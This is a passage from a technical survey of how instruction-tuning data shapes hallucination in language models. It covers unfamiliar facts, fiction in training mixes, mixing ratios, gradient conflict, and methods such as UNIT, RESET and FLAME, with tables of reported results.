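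The solution is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples, for the same reason that the best probability of inventing an answer in the Elena Marsh example equalled the share of invented answers.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice exam questions. In both training sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were only B or C in the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards an even guess over all four letters, and the model trained on the second moved towards an even guess between B and C. The sets differed only in their answers to unfamiliar questions, so those answers must have shaped the guessing.

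The same team then trained models on trivia questions. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the team replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model more often declined unfamiliar test questions instead of answering wrongly. When they put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, the model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance therefore has to know which questions are unfamiliar to it.

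Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set that was half unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and stayed there even after 50 epochs. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point. Out of 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong and declined the other 41, whereas the ordinary model got 43 right and 57 wrong. The relabelled model therefore made 35 fewer errors but gave 7 fewer correct answers, which is a good trade for medical questions but perhaps not for a pub quiz.

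Rewards can also shape how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, guessing could never do worse than declining, and the model guessed. When declining scored 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right had an expected score of 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when *p* is above 60%, and the model learned to decline on unfamiliar questions.

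The researchers extended the idea to biographies and to plot summaries of real films and books, which must accurately report a story someone else invented. For *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the model trained on example answers generated a summary about a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy, which would be acceptable in a children's story but not in a factual summary. Another model was trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward model built to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims, and its summary described the series only as short films with puppets. This further training raised the share of true claims from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries, without reducing the number of true claims.

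### Borrowed phrases and longer answers

The false details may also come from the fine-tuning examples. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) asked four experts to mark false or unhelpful phrases in answers from fine-tuned Llama 2 models, then look for the source of those phrases in the training data. One model's answer about the largest and shortest words in English apparently used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

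When the researchers had updated all of the model's weights, the experts linked 87% of 1,000 marked phrases to a training example on a related concept. They linked only 13.9% of 500 phrases when the researchers had used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experts judged these links after the fact, and a loosely similar answer is easy to find among thousands. A keyword from the false answer had only a 61.6% chance of appearing in its supposed source. Chance resemblance is a weaker explanation for the large gap between the two training methods, so the model probably did borrow from its training examples, even if 87% is too high.

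Training on long answers may also teach a model to invent. Ghosh and colleagues found that models trained on longer answers write longer answers, which often start out accurate but then include invented details to fill the space. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 detailed answers drawn from community forums, and had GPT-4 condense each answer. A model trained on the condensed set was more factual and more helpful, though its answers had less depth.

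The condensed answers were shorter and contained fewer facts that the model didn't know, so either change could explain the improvement. The short-answer experiments show that unfamiliar facts do harm when length stays fixed. To isolate the effect of length, somebody would have to train on long answers that contain only familiar facts.

Comparing whole datasets leaves even more causes that can't be separated. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model from early 2023, on different instruction sets and had GPT-4 check the resulting models' answers in five subject areas. This table averages their results over the five areas. Every set has 40,000 instructions except the enlarged one, which has 100,000.

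| Training instructions | Answers with at least one false claim | Average share of false claims in an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (FLAN) | 64.1% | 28.7% |
| Chat (ShareGPT) | 61.1% | 22.9% |
| Machine-written (Self-Instruct) | 63.0% | 27.7% |
| Machine-written, more complex | 59.9% | 25.0% |
| Machine-written, enlarged | 57.7% | 25.8% |
| Enlarged set, without the easiest and hardest | 49.5% | 24.2% |

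Li and colleagues report that chat data leads to less hallucination and task-specific data to more, and the table shows a modest difference in that direction. The rates are high because the researchers chose questions likely to cause errors. They also conclude that overly complex instructions increase hallucination, but this fits their numbers poorly. The more complex set did better than the ordinary machine-written set on nine of the ten measurements behind these averages.

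The biggest improvement came from leaving out instructions that were very easy or very hard for LLaMA to predict. This filter may have removed unfamiliar material, but it assessed the instructions, not the facts in the answers. ShareGPT's real conversations differ from FLAN's exercises in length, topic and tone, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### Cutting or flagging unfamiliar claims

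Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, edit the training answers claim by claim. Their first step is to measure how uncertain the base model is about each claim. At every word of the claim, they look at the alternatives the model considers likely, and another model sorts these into ones that mean the same, ones that contradict the original, and ones that do neither. The score is

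c = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

uncertainty of the claim = 1 − (product of c over its words)

A model might claim that London's first coffee house opened in 1652. If it gives 20% to 1652, 60% to other years and 20% to unrelated words, then the probability of 1652 among the years alone is c = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the model is certain of the claim's other words, the claim has an uncertainty of 75%.

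The method they call UNIT-cut deletes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model rewrites what is left into fluent answers. If an answer loses all its claims, an apology replaces it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on LFRQA, a set of long factual answers in seven fields, with and without LIMA. GPT-4o then judged how informative the new models' answers were compared with those of a model trained on LIMA alone. The results for biographies, using all of LFRQA, were:

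| Model and training data | True claims, original → cut | Informativeness, original → cut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA | 50.2% → 70.5% | 15.6 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8% → 64.3% | 26.3 → 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA | 49.6% → 54.4% | 47.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6% → 49.9% | 36.3 → 44.7 |

An informativeness score of 50 would mean a draw with the comparison model. Accuracy rose in all 32 comparisons, including those that used smaller portions of LFRQA and a second test on less famous subjects. Llama's informativeness dropped every time, while Qwen's often rose. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because GPT-4o had instructions to ignore truth when it judged how informative an answer was, so removing an invented date counted as losing information.

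Unfamiliar facts hurt these models even though they trained for only three epochs. This conflicts with the earlier finding that the harm appears late in training and that stopping early avoids it. One possible explanation is that a model needs many epochs to memorise an obscure population figure but only a few to learn that a good answer about a city includes its population. Short answers to trivia questions teach less about what to include than long answers do.

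To keep the detail, Wu and colleagues also tried UNIT-ref, which leaves each training answer whole and adds a note listing the claims the model is unsure of. The trained model then writes such notes itself. Neither the accuracy nor the informativeness of the main answer changed significantly, so the method helps only if the notes flag the false claims. The notes scored only 50% to 55% at separating false claims from true ones, on a scale where random flagging scores 50%. Even with the best possible threshold, the uncertainty measure would have reached only about 57% to 66%, because a model can be sure of false claims and unsure of true ones.

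The uncertainty measure would give the wrong result for a story. In the earlier example of the pig's rocket, the model gave "tin" 40% and three other materials 60%. Those materials contradict "tin", so the sentence would have an uncertainty of 60%, and UNIT-cut might delete it. The researchers warn that the measure may not suit creative writing and apply it only to requests for information. Repairing a full instruction-tuning mix this way therefore requires separating those requests from the stories first.

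### Whether fiction teaches the same habit

A video game story about Elena Marsh also gives her a birthplace. The writer made it up, so the model can't have learned it earlier, and the loss is calculated just as it was for Whitby. Training can again lower the loss by making the model more likely to name a specific place, which is what the user wants in a story. The hypothesis is that some of this tendency carries over to factual prompts, so that training on legitimate fiction has the same side effect as training on unfamiliar facts.

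Invention learned from fiction need not carry over to factual answers, since a sufficiently flexible model can learn to invent on one kind of prompt and report facts on another. But the results of Dang and colleagues give some reason to expect that it will. Training did the most damage when all the facts of one kind were unfamiliar, as birthplaces are in fiction about invented people. Errors also spread through similar wording, and "She was born in" can appear in a novel or a biography. However, the training examples Dang and colleagues used were plain factual questions that gave no sign that invention was welcome, whereas "Tell me a story" gives a strong one. Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts because such facts might behave differently from real ones.

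Anthropic's work on persona vectors offers a way to examine this before training. In a 2025 paper, Chen, Arditi and colleagues asked a model the same questions under two sets of instructions, one telling it to make up facts and the other telling it to admit what it didn't know. They averaged the model's internal activations over each group of answers and subtracted:

v = mean activation when inventing − mean activation when honest

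Adding this vector to the activations made the model hallucinate more. To assess a training set, they measured how far each example answer lies along *v*, and subtracted the same measurement for the answer the model would have given by itself:

score = average of [a(x, example answer) − a(x, model's own answer)] · v / |v|

Here *a* is the mean activation over an answer. In experiments on two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the models hallucinated more after fine-tuning on training sets with higher scores. Scoring a collection of short stories would show whether deliberate fiction moves a model in the same direction as making up facts. A high score would only predict more hallucination, so one would still have to train a model on the stories and check its factual answers.

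No published experiment appears to have done this with fiction alone. The UNIT results on mixed data offer a hint. Adding LIMA, which covers more than factual questions, to LFRQA lowered the share of true claims in all 16 comparisons, by 0.7 to 9.8 points. But LIMA also adds long answers and new facts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from the effect of changing the kind of prompt. *HARPO* (2026) includes a model trained only on creative-writing prompts, but it uses reinforcement learning instead of example answers.

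*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) isolates the effect of fiction more cleanly, but in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. It compares two versions of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on Wikipedia and novels. The Wikipedia-only version was better overall at predicting Wikipedia text, while the novels helped with words such as "you" and "could". The test doesn't measure whether a model states facts correctly, and the Wikipedia-only version had the advantage of training only on the kind of text used in the test.

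The closest match in fine-tuning is *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), which trained a model purely to write books. It started from a base model instead of a ready-made assistant because assistant training can conflict with unreliable narrators and characters who lie. Afterwards the model still solved roughly half the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that tests reasoning, not knowledge of the world. The only leakage the paper describes between fact and fiction was of fact into fiction, when the model sometimes added real historical figures to historical novels where they were irrelevant to the story.

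## What changing the proportions of the mix does

If stories in an instruction-tuning mix teach a model to invent facts, the simplest remedy is to use fewer stories or more factual examples. The model trains on the mix in batches, small groups of examples that each produce one update to the weights. In a batch of 100 with 75 stories and 25 histories, the sampling proportion of stories is 75%.

To give the histories more influence, the developer could change the batch to 50 of each, or keep the batch as it is and multiply the loss of every history by 3. This multiplier, called a loss weight, gives the 25 histories as much effect on the update as the 75 stories. The two methods have the same effect on average, but with the loss weight an error in a single history counts three times. Drawing more histories avoids this only until the new ones run out. After that the model sees the same ones again,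 and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, long repetition of unfamiliar facts caused the damage.

An even split of creative and factual examples can still weight training toward one type, because the SFT loss is a sum over tokens. If each story has 900 tokens and each factual answer has 100, a batch with equal numbers of each gets 90% of its loss terms from stories.

Developers can also train in stages, using only one kind of example first and only the other afterwards. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining text sources on a much finer scale, that of individual batches, while pretraining a 750-million-parameter model. Batches that contained every source led to better test results than batches from a single source, whether the researchers picked that source at random or in rotation.

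### When two kinds of training conflict

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each update moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Two tasks conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative, because a step that lowers one loss then raises the other. Suppose a model has only two weights, and at some point in training the gradients are

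g_fact = (3, 1) and g_story = (−2, 2)

g_fact · g_story = 3 · (−2) + 1 · 2 = −4

Lowering the second weight reduces both losses, but the two tasks need opposite changes to the first. If a share *w* of the batch is factual, the update uses the average gradient g = w · g_fact + (1 − w) · g_story. A step of size 0.01 then changes each loss by about −0.01 times the inner product of *g* with that task's own gradient:

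change in factual loss ≈ −0.01 · (14w − 4)

change in story loss ≈ −0.01 · (8 − 12w)

| Factual share of the batch | Factual loss | Story loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.040 | −0.080 |
| 25% | +0.005 | −0.050 |
| 50% | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| 75% | −0.065 | +0.010 |
| 100% | −0.100 | +0.040 |

Both losses fall when the factual share is between 29% and 67%. Conflicting tasks can therefore improve together at the right ratio, unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The Elena Marsh prompt is an exception because examples of inventing and examples of reporting push the same probability in opposite directions.

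Gradients also change during training, so a ratio that is good at the start may be poor later. The PiKE method therefore keeps adjusting each source's share, using the size and noise of its gradient.

Li and colleagues found that conflict was rare in their pretraining runs. They measured the cosine between gradients, which is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. In the example above it is −0.45. For a model with a billion parameters and text in six languages, it seldom fell below −0.1, and for different kinds of English text it was mostly positive. But pretraining on web text is very different from fine-tuning on stories and biographies, and a cosine near zero doesn't guarantee that training on one task leaves another unharmed.

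Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, show this with reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters. They trained it on code, then mathematics, then multiple-choice questions, then creative writing. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after the multiple-choice stage and 57.7 after the creative writing stage. Yet when they trained on all four at once, the cosine similarity between the gradients for mathematics and multiple-choice questions stayed close to zero throughout. The gradients consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and agreed in others, which can cancel out in the total.

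Curvature is another reason, and they give the formula for it. If later training moves the weights by δ, the earlier task's loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

where *H* describes how quickly the gradient *g* itself changes. At the end of a successful stage *g* is close to zero, so its inner product with any later update is close to zero as well. The second term can still be large. Take a mathematics loss of ½ · (100x² + y²) in a model with weights *x* and *y*, trained to its minimum at (0, 0). Moving *x* by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while moving *y* by the same amount adds only 0.005. How much harm later training does depends on which weights it happens to move.

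The creative-writing stage raised the writing score from 81.8 to 86.5 and left the multiple-choice score at 62.3. Ding and colleagues also compared the most active 10% of neurons on each task. The sets for mathematics and multiple-choice questions overlapped by 52%, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either, while the creative-writing set overlapped by only 26% to 30% with that of any other task. These results are mild evidence that training on stories won't damage factual recall, but they come from single training runs, and a model that picks the right option in an exam can still invent dates in a biography.

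### Open-ended instructions and source-based answers

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closer to studying the conflict between inventing and reporting. They compared open-ended instructions with tasks that supply a source, such as summarising a news story or answering a question from given passages. They removed examples with a source from the open-ended set to keep the two separate.

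In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the source-based tasks and then on about 257,000 open-ended instructions. After the second stage, GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers to new open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness in summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, according to another model that checked whether the source supported each sentence. The drop was relatively small on tasks that involved copying a phrase from the source. For example, when given a source on how to draw a spider's web, the model summarised some of the steps before the second stage. Afterwards, it called the text a simple tutorial and a great way to practise drawing, which the source doesn't say.

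Open-ended training had also made the answers longer, so the researchers separately examined answers no longer than the reference answer and answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the long answers.

The second experiment took the opposite approach, adding source-based training to Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations. The rating for open-ended instructions fell from 0.79 to 0.49. When asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original model wrote about a fluffy creature waddling after its mother, while the retrained one gave something like a dictionary definition, about a duck without its adult plumage. Shorter answers explain part of this fall. The rating dropped by 36.8% in a random sample, but by 22.0% among answers whose length had hardly changed.

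In both experiments, the second stage contained nothing from the first. They therefore show how much a model forgets when one kind of training stops, rather than what a mix does. To test a mix, Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna on both kinds of data together, repeating examples from the smaller datasets until all the datasets were the same size.

| Training after Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, written answers | Faithfulness, copied phrases | Open-ended instructions |
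|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Source-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET with fewer, better examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The researchers describe plain mixing as a strong but suboptimal baseline. In their results, it removed most of the trade-off, regaining 26 of the 30 points lost on open-ended instructions while lowering faithfulness by at most 2 points. They tried only one ratio, so another might have narrowed the gap further.

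To improve on mixing, they propose RESET, short for Rejection Sampling for Continued Self-instruction Tuning. It starts from the mixed model and a random subset of the training prompts. The model answers each prompt seven times, with a different sampling setting each time, such as temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7. Automatic judges then score every answer:

score = task performance + 2 · (instruction rating or faithfulness)

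The second part of the score is the instruction rating for open-ended prompts and faithfulness for prompts with a source. Suppose one summary scores 0.40 for overlap with the reference summary and 0.50 for faithfulness, and another scores 0.30 and 0.90. Faithfulness counts double, so the totals are 1.40 and 2.10, and RESET keeps the second summary even though it resembles the reference less. The best answer to each prompt goes into a new training set of 8,000 examples, 2,000 from each of four datasets. The mixed model then trains on this set once at a lower learning rate.

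The last row of the table comes from a variant that sampled twice as many answers, replaced GPT-4 with a weaker model as the judge, and kept only 2,000 examples. This variant did as well or better with a quarter of the data. Wu and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, which is plausible, but they changed the sampling and the judge as well as the number of examples.

RESET changes the example answers and keeps the proportions equal, so its gains suggest that the answers in the mix matter at least as much as their proportions. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same kinds of automatic score to select the training answers and to grade the final models. Scores also rose on datasets the researchers had kept out of training, so the model didn't just memorise its training sources.

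This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the conflict between facts and fiction. The open-ended prompts include factual questions as well as stories, and GPT-4 gave one rating for accuracy and creativity combined. The researchers suggest separating creative prompts from those that need world knowledge. The study also measured faithfulness, not factuality, and both models date from 2023.

### Creative examples that need general data

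Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) isolate creative examples more cleanly in *COIG-Writer*. Their dataset has 1,665 pieces of Chinese writing in 51 genres, from poems and martial-arts fiction to advertisements. For each piece, annotators wrote a prompt that could have led to it and a reasoning trace describing the decisions a writer might have made. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 1,665 examples plus different amounts of general data, half Chinese and half English.

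Four graders compared each model's writing with that of a model trained on 20,000 general examples and no creative ones, without knowing which model had written which text. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

| General examples added | Creative to general | Win rate, Chinese | Win rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no general data | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 1 : 1.2 | 42.2% | 30.0% |
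| 10,000 | 1 : 6 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 20,000 | 1 : 12 | 62.8% | 46.5% |

The model trained only on creative examples was a worse creative writer than the one trained only on general data. The creative examples helped only in the largest mix, which had nearly 22,000 examples in total. According to the researchers, the creative-only model wrote well-structured stories in stilted language, while the general-only model wrote fluent paragraphs that didn't connect.

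In English, the creative examples never helped. The last English figure is close enough to 50% to count as a draw, since with 353 prompts chance alone could shift the result by about 5 points. Part of the problem was that the model trained only on creative examples answered 12% of English prompts in Chinese. The model trained on the largest mix did so for about 1%.

The 1 to 12 mix, which the researchers call a threshold, was only the largest they tried, and the win rate was still rising. The creative set stayed the same size throughout, so changing the ratio also changed the total amount of training. A mix of 833 creative and 10,000 general examples would have the same ratio with half the data, and comparing the two mixes would show whether the ratio or the total matters. The graders judged writing quality and didn't check facts, so the study doesn't show whether the creative examples made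 the model less accurate. It does show that cutting general data to make room for stories can make the model's stories worse.

### What earlier mixing studies found

Researchers had been testing combinations of instruction data since 2023, mostly without creative writing. In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on every combination of three datasets, using 20,000 examples from each. The datasets were Alpaca (general instructions), CodeAlpaca (programming tasks) and P3 (older language-processing tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions). GPT-4 scored the models' answers on several qualities, including factuality on a scale from 0 to 100.

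| Training data | Factuality, 7B model | Factuality, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| CodeAlpaca | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| P3 | 40.0 | 42.4 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 54.4 | 61.0 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All three | 53.0 | 55.6 |

The 7B model trained on P3 had the best average on standard benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice. In longer answers, it scored lowest for factuality, even though P3 might look like the most factual of the three sets. GPT-4 also gave it by far the lowest marks for completeness, so the factuality score may partly reflect very short answers. Either way, adding question-and-answer data to a mix doesn't automatically make an assistant's longer answers more accurate.

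P3 also made the model worse at programming. The 13B model solved 15.4% of coding problems before fine-tuning and 0.3% after training on P3 alone, but 18.2% when the mix also contained CodeAlpaca. As in *Dancing in Chains*, most of the damage came from leaving out a kind of task.

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA models of up to 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and general conversation. Mixing the three kinds of data helped when there was little of each and caused conflicts when there was plenty. The amount of each kind mattered more than the ratio, except that code performance did depend on the ratio, apparently because the conversations also contained code in a different style from the coding dataset. Removing code and mathematics from the conversations reduced the conflict. If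 conflict is worst between examples that look alike but call for different answers, a real biography and a fictional one could interfere with each other more than a biography and a sonnet, though nobody has tested this for creative and factual data.

They also compared orders of training. The table gives the results for the 7B model, where the conversation score runs from 1 to 10.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Conversation |
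|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 11.1% | 10.4% | 5.88 |
| Everything mixed | 47.5% | 14.6% | 5.76 |
| Code, then mathematics, then conversation | 31.4% | 15.9% | 5.72 |
| Code and mathematics, then conversation | 32.6% | 15.2% | 6.02 |
| The same, with 1/256 of the code and mathematics kept in the second stage | 41.9% | 17.7% | 6.08 |

The last row shows their method, dual-stage mixed fine-tuning. The model first trains on all the specialised data, then on the general data with a small sample of the specialised data mixed in. Adding that sample regained 9 of the 15 points in mathematics that the staged model had lost compared with full mixing, and the conversation score also rose slightly. Larger samples raised the mathematics and code scores but lowered the conversation score.

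A comparable recipe for an assistant would train on factual answers first, then include a few of them in a later stage of training on stories. Dong and colleagues say they didn't test creative generation, so the right size for such a sample is unknown. The short repair runs by Ding and colleagues also suggest that a little training on earlier material can help. After their creative-writing stage, a brief return to mathematics raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, while the writing score fell by only about half a point.

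### Calculating the proportions

Trying every possible mix is too expensive for a large model. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, estimate the best one from small training runs. They assume that the loss on held-out examples of kind *i* follows

Lᵢ = Cᵢ · (Nᵢ + kᵢ · Mᵢ^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of training tokens of kind *i*, and Mᵢ is the number of all other tokens. The term with kᵢ converts the other tokens into an equivalent amount of kind *i*, because practice on one task can help with another. Eᵢ is the loss that no amount of data removes. To find the constants, the researchers train on a small, even mix, then repeat the run with a third, half, twice and three times as much of each kind. A solver then finds the shares that give the lowest total loss for the full budget.

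The exponent βᵢ determines how quickly returns diminish. It was 0.051 for general instructions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so doubling that data would remove only about 3.5% of the avoidable loss, ignoring any gains from training on other tasks. Once one kind of data has a reasonable share, adding tokens of another kind usually helps more, and every kind stays in the mix.

In tests with general instructions, mathematics and code, the calculated mix's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was on average within 0.66% of that of the best of 21 mixes. The researchers then reweighted the six skills in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and compared average benchmark scores.

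| Model | Original shares | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Calculated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The calculated shares were best for two models and second best for the third, but a simple rule scored within about half a point of them, or higher, each time. On a test of precise instruction-following, the two Llama models did much worse with the calculated shares than with the original ones, and the larger model's score fell from 65.3 to 51.2. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the calculated shares required more examples of this skill than the collection had, so the researchers had to repeat examples. A developer who wants more high-quality stories or carefully checked biographies could face the same shortage.

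Their benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, but not creative writing. *Beyond Similarity* (2025) describes a related method that uses gradients to choose individual training examples instead of setting the proportions of the mix. Its multi-task test combines school mathematics with general reasoning, so it doesn't compare creative and factual results either. Ding and colleagues report both writing and multiple-choice scores, but they use reinforcement learning and don't search for the best ratio.

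Stories could easily be added to Li and colleagues' calculation, but the result might not show whether they harm factual accuracy. The calculation minimises loss, and in a 300-token history of coffee a wrong date affects only a few tokens, so the loss mostly reflects wording. When the researchers reweighted another collection, Orca, lower loss didn't lead to better benchmark scores. The values of kᵢ they report for their three kinds of data are all positive, so in the fitted formula every kind of data helps the others. If stories make the model worse at biographies, kᵢ for biographies would have to be negative, and a developer would need to measure factual accuracy directly to know whether the formula had captured the harm.

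### What a ratio can and can't fix

Changing the proportions works best when the model has had too few examples of one task. The largest losses in these studies came from training stages with no examples of the earlier task, and adding a small share of them often recovered much of the lost performance. If an assistant becomes less accurate after a round of training on stories, the first thing to check is whether that round included any factual answers. The gradient example also shows why a moderate change can help both tasks when one kind of example dominates the batch.

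The model can't learn from the ratio of creative to factual examples which kind of answer an ambiguous prompt calls for, and changing the ratio doesn't correct poor example answers. If a third of the factual examples contain facts the model never learned, doubling the factual share also doubles the number of examples that encourage guessing.

Alpaca, ShareGPT and Open Assistant all contain both creative and factual requests, so giving one of these datasets more weight increases both. To change the balance between the two, a developer first has to label each prompt as creative or factual.

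## Sorting instructions by whether they need facts

A developer can label thousands of prompts cheaply by asking a language model whether each one needs facts. FLAME, which Lin and colleagues developed at Meta and the University of Waterloo in 2024, relies on such labels. It trains a model differently on prompts that need facts and prompts that don't, first in SFT and then in preference training. It is still the clearest test of separating the two kinds of training by prompt.

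### Labelling the prompts

The ordinary SFT model labels each instruction by answering yes or no to whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It marked 1,013 of the 3,200 Open Assistant instructions, just under a third, as fact-based. These include the history of coffee and a question about the Commodore 64, an early home computer. The remaining instructions include the pig story and a question about how a child feels after falling over.

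Some of the labels are odd. The model labelled a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-based, although Wikipedia is little use for checking the solution. It labelled "Can you tell me a bit about what has gone into your creation?" as not fact-based, although that question has a true answer that a chatbot could easily get wrong. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the labels match human judgement.

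### Training on the model's own answers

Training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues had the pretrained Llama-2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and then ten more using retrieved passages. The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, but the model trained on them had a FActScore of 35.7, compared with 37.9 for the model trained on the biographies from memory. Training on retrieved facts that were unfamiliar to the model probably taught it to guess.

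DPO did more damage. When the researchers used retrieved biographies as the preferred answers and biographies from memory as the rejected ones, the score fell to 23.5, with 34.9 wrong facts per biography. Such pairs may mostly train the model to include details it hasn't learned. When both answers came from the model's memory and the more accurate one was preferred, the score rose to 41.6.

FLAME therefore replaces the human answers to fact-based prompts with the pretrained model's own. It gives the model five similar instructions with human answers, as examples of how an assistant replies, and the model then writes ten answers from what it learned in pretraining. FLAME keeps the human answers for all other prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-2 70B.

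| Llama-2 70B | FActScore, biographies | Correct / wrong facts | Win rate against ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, shown five example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | not tested |
| Ordinary SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 50.0% |
| SFT on its own answers for every prompt | 48.5 | 19.6 / 20.6 | 48.1% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary SFT made the biographies longer, with about six more correct facts than the pretrained model's but twice as many wrong ones. FLAME's version removed a little over half of the extra errors and lost only about one correct fact.

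To measure the win rate, a GPT-4 model compared answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness. With that many prompts, chance can shift the result by about 3.5 points, so all the win rates in this table are compatible with a draw.

### Adding preference pairs for accuracy

In the standard DPO stage, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each generated instruction and scores them from 1 to 5 for how well they follow it. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. FLAME keeps these roughly 18,600 pairs for every kind of prompt and, for fact-based prompts only, adds 4,211 pairs that compare accuracy.

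The factuality reward, like FActScore, is the share of an answer's claims that a model judges true, in this case after reading ten retrieved passages. The answer with the highest share is preferred and the one with the lowest is rejected. The researchers discard the pair if the answers' instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5, so that accuracy remains the main difference between them.

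This reward is a rough guide. When the researchers used it to rank answers by their number of errors, the correlation with a human ranking was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

The next table shows the effect of each part. AlpacaFact consists of the 241 AlpacaEval instructions that the model classified as fact-based, and FAVA is a separate set of 141 prompts that require knowledge. The win rate is now measured against a model trained with ordinary SFT and standard DPO.

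| Training | Biographies | Correct / wrong facts per biography | AlpacaFact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, accuracy pairs only | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| Ordinary SFT, both kinds of pair | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
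| FLAME's SFT, standard DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| FLAME's SFT, both kinds of pair | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

Standard DPO made the model far more helpful but added about eight wrong facts to each biography. Training on accuracy pairs alone improved helpfulness less, to a win rate of 40.8%, but removed about three wrong facts per biography. The full method, in the last row, was as helpful as standard DPO and gave more correct facts and fewer wrong ones. Its biographies were still less accurate than those FLAME's SFT model wrote before any DPO (49.5).

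On biographies, 4.0 of the 5.6 points gained over standard training came from changing the SFT answers. On the other two test sets, most of the gain came from adding the accuracy pairs.

Lin and colleagues' own comparison gives little support to their reason for keeping the two rewards separate, which was that a single score gives accuracy too little weight. When they instead chose the accuracy pairs by a weighted sum of both rewards, the biography score was almost the same and the win rate fell by only 1.6 points.

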